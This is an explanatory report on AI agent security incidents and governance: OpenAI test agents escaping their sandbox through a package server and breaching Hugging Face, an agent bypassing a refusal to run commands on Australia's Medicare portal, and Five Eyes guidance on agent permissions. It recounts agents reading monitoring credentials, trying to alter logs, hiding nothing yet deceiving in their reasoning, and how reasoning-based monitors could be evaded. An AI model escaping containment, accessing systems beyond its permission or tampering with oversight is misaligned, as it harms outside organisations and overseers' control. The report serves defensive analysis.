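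When Hugging Face's investigators submitted the attackers' commands to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators instead ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on their own computers. The agents under test had no such filters, so at that point the safeguards slowed only the defenders.

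US state authorities have treated OpenAI as responsible for what its agents did. CyberScoop reports that fifteen state attorneys general wrote to demand more information and that Alabama's issued a subpoena. California's attorney general later sued. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, he alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed and poorly supervised test environment. No court has tested this allegation yet, but the warnings of May and June will probably matter more to the claim than the unknown flaws in the package server.

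### The remedies

On 20 July, OpenAI began its response by cutting off outbound network access for the affected research environment and then removing the package server from it. By 25 July, it had stopped all use of the research model and models derived from it.

OpenAI's longer-term plan restricts outbound traffic to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads may not connect to the internet, directly or indirectly, except through a cached service for particular tasks. Their code must run in virtual machines, which separate it from the underlying computer more strongly than containers do, and network controls apply both at the sandbox and across the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads can reach. These measures address the path through the package server, but every approved destination still needs the scrutiny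 that the server lacked, as the approved Teams service in EchoLeak did.

OpenAI also now has monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule makes pausing the default, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle. It still depends on people, because OpenAI was still developing a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

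The rule will also produce false alarms, because a model in a hacking test is supposed to attack something. Responders could resolve many alarms by checking what the agent attacked. The test allows attacks on the program in the task but never on the package server, whatever the agent's reasons.

OpenAI has also promised to decide who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Who approves restarts is the most relevant to what happened in July, because that person would need to know everything earlier responders had seen.

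There is some evidence that the monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded incident through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is an easy test because OpenAI designed the system with this incident in mind. A case in September is more convincing. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

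An alert is useful only if the responder can stop the agent. David Robinson, who led safety transparency work at OpenAI until he resigned, cites a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He argues that the company fixes safety problems only after they appear. OpenAI's plan partly fits that description, since much of it addresses weaknesses the agents had already found.

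### Whether the controls are independent

OpenAI concludes that no single control is fully reliable, and that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. Two controls are independent if whatever defeats one doesn't also defeat the other.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Let *p* and *q* be the chances that two barriers fail for separate reasons, and let *c* be the chance of a shared fault that opens both. The chance that both fail is

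*c* + (1 − *c*)*pq*.

If *p* and *q* are each 1 in 100 and the barriers fail independently, both fail in 1 case in 10,000. A shared fault that disables both in 1 case in 200 raises that to about 1 in 196. Strengthening either barrier then hardly helps, because the shared fault causes almost all of the cases where both fail.

The package server was a weakness in two separate barriers, the sandbox and the network controls, because both allowed access to it. On 9 July, an agent broke out of its sandbox and took control of the virtual machine around it. When it then tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's outbound controls correctly refused the connection, so the agent went through the package server instead.

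Monitoring was not fully independent of the agents either. On 19 July, agents that had broken into OpenAI's own cloud systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these to interfere with its monitoring, but a control loses much of its value if the program it monitors can obtain its credentials. Agents also tried many times to alter records of their actions, but OpenAI found no attempt that changed the logs its graders and monitors read.

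The agents defeated barriers one at a time over several days and kept what they gained. This casts doubt on OpenAI's further claim that attackers must get past independent controls simultaneously. On 19 July, a different model in a separate run found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used it to make itself an administrator again. Independent barriers delay an attacker that can store its progress, but somebody has to use that time to notice the first breach and undo it, which includes replacing every key that the agents could have copied.

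The new monitoring relies partly on reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts. In July, the models described their deceptions openly in that reasoning. A model that stopped disclosing its deceptions there would weaken the monitoring without attacking it. The network restrictions would still apply to that model, unless it could reach something able to change them.

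## The Australian Medicare portal: an agent on another organisation's system

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its records of earlier training and test runs for other organisations they might have affected. It found that on 18 June 2026 an agent had opened non-public files on a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes this as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The damage appears to have been small, but Services Australia had no part in OpenAI's training and didn't learn of the access for almost three months.

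### A research question and a refusal

OpenAI trains its models to find and interpret public information by giving them research questions. In this case, the question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's statement at length. OpenAI expected the model to answer from published statistics. OpenAI never intended to release the model, which was experimental and ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products.

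After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent turned to Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the portal refused the agent's request and that the agent then bypassed the refusal. OpenAI later told the agency that the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament, puts this at about 4 to 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

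OpenAI says the breach was accidental and does not mention an outside attacker. The agent seems to have been trying to get the answer to its question, so over-eagerness is the most likely of the four causes of unauthorised action.

### The files and data involved

OpenAI's review found activity affecting four Australian public bodies. The table follows its statement as IT-Online reproduces it.

| Body | What the models obtained or did | What they did not access |
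|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | Individual patient or client records |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Retrieved application settings, operational logs and website metadata | Individuals' crime records |
| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics | Medical records and identifiable survey responses |
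| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Retrieved aggregate statistics that appear to have been public; failed to bypass access controls | Individual medical records |

These findings come from the company whose models were responsible, but the government's statements support the most important one. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the Medicare portal contained aggregated statistics and no individual patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the available evidence showed no wider compromise of the network. Both spoke in September, while the forensic investigation was still under way.

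OpenAI told Services Australia in its first email, on 10 September, that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Credentials can matter more than the statistics did because they may give access to other systems. An agency that believes its credentials are safe also has less reason to replace them.

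Accounts of the other three sites also differ. Australian officials first said that the model's access to them was authorised and involved only public information. OpenAI later said it was unclear how much of the Victorian information should have been accessible.

### Whose permission counts

An agent that uses another organisation's website needs permission from two parties. Its operator, in this case OpenAI, decides whether it may browse the web and for what purpose. The website's owner decides who may use its files. Even if OpenAI had told its agent to visit every government website in Australia, the agent would have had no right to open Services Australia's internal files.

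OpenAI has described the failure in two ways. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that its models accessed government websites in ways they were "not authorised to". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that they had done so in ways they were "not directed to", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the first is about the system owner's permission, which an agent can lack even when it follows its operator's directions exactly.

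A technical opening doesn't give an agent that authority. A server's response shows what its software allows, but a flaw can make the software allow things the owner has forbidden. The Medicare portal's server had access to internal files that visitors weren't supposed to see, and the agent got the server to use that access for it. This made the server a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, an undated page that covers Medicare's online services, tells people who notice a weakness not to test the agency's systems or try to access them to check for risks. The page is written for people, but a company can hardly claim more freedom for its software than the agency gives a well-meaning security researcher.

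Permission is harder to judge when an organisation gives access unintentionally. The New South Wales crime bureau's public mapping tool gives each visitor's browser the credentials it needs to request data. The bureau clearly wants visitors to load maps but probably doesn't want them to read its operational logs, some of which its system returned to the model. In the Victorian case, OpenAI says that whether access was permitted depends on the health information agency's access policies. That is the right test, because a key can work for people the agency didn't intend to have it.

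An agent often can't find such policies, so its operator has to choose a cautious default. The operator could require the agent to stop when a site refuses a request, and not to use any credential it wasn't given for the task. Claude Code's auto mode already has a rule against using credentials the agent finds by chance. Conflux and Progent could enforce such defaults, but their rules come from the organisation or user that the agent serves, so they don't cover what the owner of an outside system permits unless somebody adds it.

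### Controls on each side

OpenAI controlled which sites its agent could reach, what kinds of requests it could send and who monitored its activity. A list of permitted sites would have given little protection by itself, because the Medicare portal publishes the kind of statistics the task needed and a sensible list might well have included it.

Limits on the agent's requests could have done more. An agent that researches published figures needs to open pages, run ordinary queries and download tables, not to run commands on the server. But the agent sent its commands through the same public interface that handles ordinary queries, so a rule that checked only the address would have let them through. OpenAI would have needed a rule that checked the content of each request. It could also have given the agent saved copies of published pages, so that nothing the agent wrote reached the agency,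 but then the agent couldn't have run new queries on interactive sites.

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing its logs. Information Age reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". But a log can't stop an intrusion unless a person or a monitoring program reads it while the agent is still running.

Services Australia controlled authentication and file permissions on the portal. The portal's server carried out commands from a visitor who hadn't logged in. Its software could also read internal program files and settings and create new files. A service that publishes statistics may need some of that access to run, but tighter file permissions would have left less for an intruder to find after getting past the first barrier. The most valuable protection was the absence of patient records on the portal, which limited the damage when the other controls failed.

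The agency also failed to detect the intrusion. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the hearing was told that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it.

A human attacker could have used these weaknesses too, so Services Australia needed to fix them whatever OpenAI did. Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that a questioner at the hearing asked Kwon whether an OpenAI model could break into water, gas or oil facilities, and he replied that this would depend on each provider's security. That is a reasonable prediction of whether an attempt would succeed, but it doesn't make the provider responsible for the attempt, which only the agent's operator can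 prevent.

### Three delays

Once prevention had failed on both sides, the agency could protect itself only if somebody noticed the access and told it. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened in Australian time. It emailed Services Australia 29 days later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard another nine days after that. The whole delay was therefore about

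54 + 29 + 9 = 92 days.

Each part has a different remedy. Live monitoring of the agent could have shortened the first 54 days. The next 29 depended on a decision at OpenAI, and the last nine on how the Australian government handled its mail.

OpenAI handled the matter as a technical issue, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026). It emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI's agent had already exploited the vulnerability, whereas such an address is reasonable for someone who has only noticed a flaw. Services Australia's page on reporting risks says it isn't for cyber-attacks and directs those reports to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency.

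The agency checked the inbox once a day. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, and staff first saw it on the afternoon of the 11th. They confirmed the flaw on the 15th, after the weekend.

OpenAI had better contacts available. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government received formal notice. Altman may not have known about the breach then. A named person at OpenAI responsible for deciding who must be told, and by when, could have made sure he knew, or could have contacted the government directly.

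During the 29 days, Services Australia couldn't repair the flaw, replace exposed credentials or check whether anyone else had got in the same way, because it didn't know there was a problem. An earlier message that separated what OpenAI knew from what it was still checking would have been more useful, and OpenAI could have corrected it as the review went on. A company might wait to establish the facts, since a mistaken warning can send an agency looking in the wrong place, but OpenAI's email was incomplete even after 29 days, if its later statement about credentials is correct.

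### The hearing and the changes since

Kwon appeared before the parliamentary inquiry into AI in Sydney on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He added that OpenAI had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information".

He told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send them regular updates. The company is also reviewing its agents' test activity back to November 2025 and has added monitoring during training. The News International reports that OpenAI had since told New South Wales about another case within 48 hours. That is much faster than the earlier 29 days, though one case is limited evidence.

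Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, said that reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was voluntary and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

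In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident. They would require companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by AI models within a set time, but the government hasn't made clear how long that will be. A new regulator would oversee security controls, evaluate models independently and impose penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

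When that period begins will also matter. If it begins when a company discovers an incident, the law would shorten a delay like OpenAI's 29 days but not the 54 days before discovery. A company that never checked its logs would not miss the deadline, so a reporting duty needs a monitoring duty too. The regulator's oversight of security controls could provide one.

Companies that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties. This makes sense when the affected organisation hasn't noticed anything, because the operator may be the only party that knows, and fear of punishment would give it a reason to stay silent.

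OpenAI is unlikely to face penalties in Australia. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation doesn't establish that the access was lawful, and in any case Services Australia had not authorised it.

The review also recommended considering a new criminal offence. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's, the offence would apply when a model engages in harmful activity and the company that developed it didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A court would examine the company's precautions, such as request limits and monitoring, and wouldn't have to decide what the agent intended.

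## The Five Eyes guidance: permissions as an organisation's duty

On 1 May 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI's agent opened files on the Medicare portal, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance on controlling AI agents. The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), makes organisations responsible for deciding an agent's permissions, enforcing them and checking them for as long as the agent runs. It is for organisations that build, sell or run agents, and offers little to one that has to deal with somebody else's agent, as Services Australia did.

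### Five groups of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with an invented case. They begin with privilege risks, because an agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do. In their example, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and assesses that access only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's trusted identity.

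Design and configuration risks come from choices made before the agent starts work. For example, a customer-support agent might have its permissions checked once, at start-up, and reuse the result. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this practice. If an attacker compromises the agent's scheduling component, the old approvals still let the agent change customers' accounts. Poor separation between systems then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

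Behaviour risks include misunderstandings, deception, injected instructions and shortcuts, such as turning off security updates to keep a server running without restarts. In the agencies' main case, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't one of the privileged IT staff, but the agent deletes the logs because its own file system access allows it.

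Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and data, because an error in one component can spread to the others. Accountability risks arise when several agents each make part of a decision, such as approving a payment, and nobody can work out which one caused a mistake.

The groups overlap. In the purchasing, support and patching cases, much of the damage depends on the agent having broader access than its work required. If the patching agent had been unable to delete logs, it could not have deleted them at the insider's request or by misreading a legitimate one.

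### The guidance as advice

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced the guidance as a set of recommendations, and the agencies can't penalise an organisation for ignoring it. Their disclaimer describes it as general material, not legal advice. A court or regulator might still consult it when judging whether an organisation took reasonable precautions. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organisations to review the guidance and recommended having a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

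The guidance's two general recommendations are that organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. About a hundred more specific recommendations cover design, development, deployment and operation. The agencies don't rank these or give figures for how well each works, so a small firm that can carry out only ten of them has little help in choosing which.

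The agencies' list also mixes controls of very different strength, such as explicit "do-not-do" rules, deny lists and limits built into the interfaces that an agent calls. A deny list outside the model can stop a call, but a "do-not-do" rule that reaches the agent only as text is no stronger than Lemkin's freeze at Replit.

### The purchasing agent from approval to removal

The agencies present the purchasing agent only as a failure, but their recommendations are detailed enough to work out how the organisation could have managed it. The table lists each decision with a mechanism that enforces it and a record for checking it later. Two of the mechanisms go a little further than the agencies' recommendations: the registry refuses agents without an owner, and permissions expire automatically unless somebody renews them.

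| Step | Decision | Mechanism | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the purpose | The agent may match invoices to orders and draft payments, but not approve them | The payment system gives it no approval function | Dated approval and risk assessment |
| Name an owner | The head of purchasing answers for the agent | The registry rejects agents without a current owner | Owner's name and any handover |
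| Give it an identity | Nobody else may use the agent's credentials | Services require the agent's own certificate | Registry entry for the certificate |
| Grant permissions | It may read orders and invoices and draft payments to approved suppliers | A policy service checks every request | Each permission, with approver, reason and end date |
| Log actions | Security staff decide what to record and who reads it | Services write to a log that the agent can't change | Requests, tools, data sources and results |
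| Review | The owner decides every 90 days what to renew | Permissions expire unless the owner renews them | Each decision and the usage behind it |
| Revoke | The owner or security staff may stop the agent | Services reject its credentials and the harness ends its session | Time of removal and a failed test login |

The purpose has to be narrower than in the original case. Approving payments and changing contracts are not low-risk tasks, so an organisation that followed the guidance would leave both to people. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never attempted any, so they presumably expect some organisations to go beyond the low-risk limit. In that case, they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

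The agencies tell organisations to define legal accountability and assign responsibility for errors, but don't say who should have it. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio proposes making the business leader who approved the agent's use accountable for the outcome, and the chief information security officer accountable for the agent's limits and how quickly someone can stop it. This suits the purchasing agent, since the head of purchasing knows whether it still needs the contract files and the security staff know how to cut it off. Both need the authority to act on what they know. OpenAI's on-call staff may have lacked that authority when they let the ExploitGym run continue.

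The agencies recommend that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The organisation keeps a registry of agents and denies access to any agent or key that isn't on it. If the purchasing agent misbehaves, security staff can find its actions in the logs and cut it off without stopping other agents. OpenAI's shared package-server credential didn't let staff trace actions to a single agent or cut off that agent alone.

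A separate identity wouldn't have prevented the attack in the agencies' case, because the attacker used the agent's genuine identity. It also doesn't prevent a confused deputy unless the services behind the agent check the rights of whoever made the request. In the patching case, that check would have stopped the insider from having the logs deleted.

Now suppose the attacker compromises the same minor tool under the narrower permissions. The attacker can't change a contract or approve a payment, but may be able to get the agent to draft an inflated payment to an approved supplier. An employee would have to notice the wrong amount before approving the payment. The agencies also recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed, and forbidding agents from changing their own privileges. If the agent delegates work, the delegation should have an expiry time and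 a record of who granted what to whom.

The logs in the original case were misleading because they showed which agent acted but not what led it to act. For each draft payment, a more useful log would record the person who made the request, the tools involved and the document that supplied the account number. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete log entries. They also warn that agents produce long, repetitive logs in which reviewers can miss important details.

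How often the owner reviews permissions determines how long unnecessary ones last. If reviews are *R* days apart and the need for a permission ends at a random time between two of them, the permission outlives the need by an average of

*R* / 2 days.

With reviews every 90 days, an unneeded permission stays in place for 45 days on average and 90 at worst. The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete, which reduce this time to almost nothing for one-off jobs. They also recommend periodically comparing the registry with the agents actually running, which can reveal unregistered agents.

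Revoking a credential may not stop an agent that is already connected. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026), which reports a survey by the access-management company Delinea, notes that some organisations can revoke credentials immediately but need more time to end the agent's session. The purchasing agent could keep working in the meantime, so the mechanism has to end its session as well as revoke its credentials. The owner must also find any other agents that rely on the purchasing agent's output, because they may keep using its last results.

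### Why policy and enforcement need each other

An access policy that is not enforced mainly restrains people who would have asked for permission anyway. In Delinea's survey, 99.7 per cent of IT and security leaders said their organisation had a formal policy on which data AI tools and agents could access, but only about 51 per cent of organisations checked access against policy in real time. Help Net Security also reports that 76 per cent of employees had at some point bypassed the approval they needed to use AI tools on work systems.

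Enforcement without an owner has the opposite problem, because it preserves permissions that nobody needs any more. Suppose the head of purchasing was responsible for the agent's work but has left, and the company has moved its correspondence with suppliers to a new system. The mail server still correctly enforces the agent's permission to use the old mailbox, because it can't detect that the permission is no longer needed. Only somebody responsible for the agent's work would know that.

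Many organisations seem to be in this position. Cequence Security, which sells protection for software interfaces and agents, found in its survey *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) that organisations had paused or abandoned 31 per cent of their agent pilots. Many of those pilots had real access, and nobody had removed their credentials. In a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 21 per cent of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*.

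With automatic expiry, the organisation relies less on people remembering to revoke permissions, since an agent without an owner soon loses its access. Somebody still has to choose the expiry period and deal with the consequences if a permission lapses during a payment run. If that happens often, staff will be tempted to set a period so long that expiry has little effect.

### Developers, deployers and the law

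No single organisation can put all of these controls in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, divides the work in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026). The Forum says developers should anticipate how organisations will use their models and improve the models' resistance to prompt injection. Deployers, who offer agents to users, should confine the agents in sandboxes, apply least privilege, watch for unusual behaviour and keep audit logs where appropriate. The Forum also gives roles to the companies that supply tools and harnesses, to the websites that agents visit, and to users, who decide how much access to grant.

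This division largely follows what each party controls. Anthropic or OpenAI can train a model to resist a planted instruction, but can't know which contracts a particular company's purchasing agent needs to read. The division also suits the Forum's members, because it leaves much of the responsibility for limiting harm to their customers. But customers can't always limit it, as the Replit and EchoLeak cases showed.

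The Frontier Model Forum agrees with the Five Eyes agencies that fixed controls outside the model are valuable, but is more doubtful about human approval. The agencies want people to approve high-impact actions and don't discuss approval fatigue. The Forum warns that users may click through requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, published two months later, supports that concern. This would be a reason to have the purchasing agent ask about unusual payments and let routine drafts go through in batches.

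The European Union's AI Act makes a similar division of work legally binding for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee and stop it. Article 15 requires the system to withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit its weaknesses. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also requires deployers to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months.

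Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the change to 27 July. An agent that only matches invoices and drafts payments to suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, so even after 2027 the company's reasons to name an owner for it would mostly come from outside the Act.

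Technical standards for agent identity are also unfinished. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). In it, NIST asks what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or last only for one task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke its keys. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate possible answers. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments, and NIST invites more there on a rolling basis.

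The Five Eyes agencies are recommending separate agent identities before there is an agreed way to build them. The Frontier Model Forum attributes part of the difficulty to existing standards such as OAuth, which assume that an application behaves predictably and that one authenticated person or machine is behind each request. A purchasing agent chooses its own steps, and each request involves both the agent and the employee it is working for. A company can issue the agent a certificate today, but its suppliers' systems may have no way to record which employee it is working for.

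### What organisations report

Several surveys from 2026 suggest that practice falls well short of the guidance. In an Illumio survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84 per cent said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49 per cent said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. If the same people answered both questions, at least 35 per cent claimed the first ability but not the second.

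Other surveys found similar gaps. The table also includes Cequence Security's survey, which had 202 respondents according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, and figures from the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*.

| Survey | Confidence | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 84% can see how AI accesses data and systems | 49% can audit every action |
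| Cequence Security | 94% are confident that agents have no excess access | 33% give agents least-privilege access |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 68% are highly confident that they can see their agents | 82% found unknown agents in the past year |

Separate identities are also uncommon. In January, the Cloud Security Alliance asked 228 IT and security professionals how their organisations identify agents, allowing more than one answer. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 36 per cent gave agents their own identity, 43 per cent used shared accounts and 31 per cent let agents work under a person's identity. Fifteen per cent were unsure who is responsible when an agent does something unwanted. According to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*, 68 per cent couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's.

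Most of these surveys have commercial sponsors that sell products for the problems reported. Illumio sells tools that contain intruders within a network, and found that organisations rarely define what an agent may reach. Delinea sells access management products, and found that agents keep access too long. Aembit, which commissioned the survey on agent identities, sells identity management for software. This doesn't make the answers false, but a sponsor chooses the questions and which results to headline.

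The answers also depend on what respondents know and how they understand the questions. A respondent who says that agents have least-privilege access may never have compared the agents' permissions with their tasks. An organisation that detects agents' mistakes well may report more incidents than one that misses them, so a high number can reflect good monitoring. To measure excess access directly, a researcher would have to compare the permissions an agent holds with those it uses over several months.

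For IBM's annual study of data breaches, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20 per cent had a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins, and badly configured cloud systems, at 27 per cent each. The Drift attacker exploited the same kinds of weakness, which organisations can fix without a better model.

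IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92 per cent of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common such controls are elsewhere. IBM also reports that 40 per cent of organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures refer to the same controls, then of every 1,000 organisations in the study, about 200 had an AI-related breach, 184 of them without controls and 16 with them. The rates would be

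184 / 600 ≈ 31 per cent without controls, and 16 / 400 = 4 per cent with them.

The study can't establish that the controls caused such a large difference. An organisation that has just had an AI-related breach is likely to conclude that its controls weren't "proper", and one with good access controls probably has better security in other ways. Every organisation in the study had suffered some kind of breach, so the rates don't apply to organisations in general. The controls also concern access to models and data rather than limits on what an agent may do. IBM sells security products, including tools for managing access.

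Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports IBM's finding that only 19 per cent of organisations said they coordinated the work of their governance and security teams. The share that required IT approval before deploying AI fell from 45 per cent in 2025 to 38 per cent. In most of these organisations, the people who write the rules for a purchasing agent may have little contact with those who configure its access.

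### The cost in usefulness

Tight limits can make an agent much less useful. An organisation often uses an agent because it can't specify every step of a task in advance, but a list of permitted actions requires it to specify a good deal. In Progent's results on AgentDyn, narrow policies blocked most useful work. The Frontier Model Forum sees a problem with granting permissions for one task and revoking them immediately afterwards. Much of an agent's value comes from recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from the user's mail, and each run would need a new grant.

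The purchasing agent has the same difficulty with invoices that arrive every day, but its permissions don't all need the same lifetime. It could keep its right to read invoices until the next review, so that routine work continues without interruption. It would need a new credential only for each batch of payments it drafts, since that step is closest to the money.

Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment, even if that reduces efficiency. They advise starting with low-risk tasks, adding access and autonomy in stages, and reducing both after failures. They also suggest considering whether a simpler tool could do the work, or whether the organisation could drop the task.

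Many organisations do the reverse, according to Nandakumara, and give a new agent wide access because nobody yet knows what it needs. They plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". This loses the advantage of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, because staff are unlikely to complain that an agent can do too much. Nandakumara, whose company sells such restrictions, suggests starting with the agent that can reach the most valuable data and writing down the three or four things it needs to do.

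Adding access in stages works better against mistakes than against attackers. If the purchasing agent handles 1,000 typical invoices without an error, its true error rate on such invoices is probably below about 0.3 per cent, which may justify letting it do more. But those invoices may not include any written to deceive it. The company should also have people attack the agent with such invoices before letting it approve payments, as the agencies' advice on adversarial testing implies.
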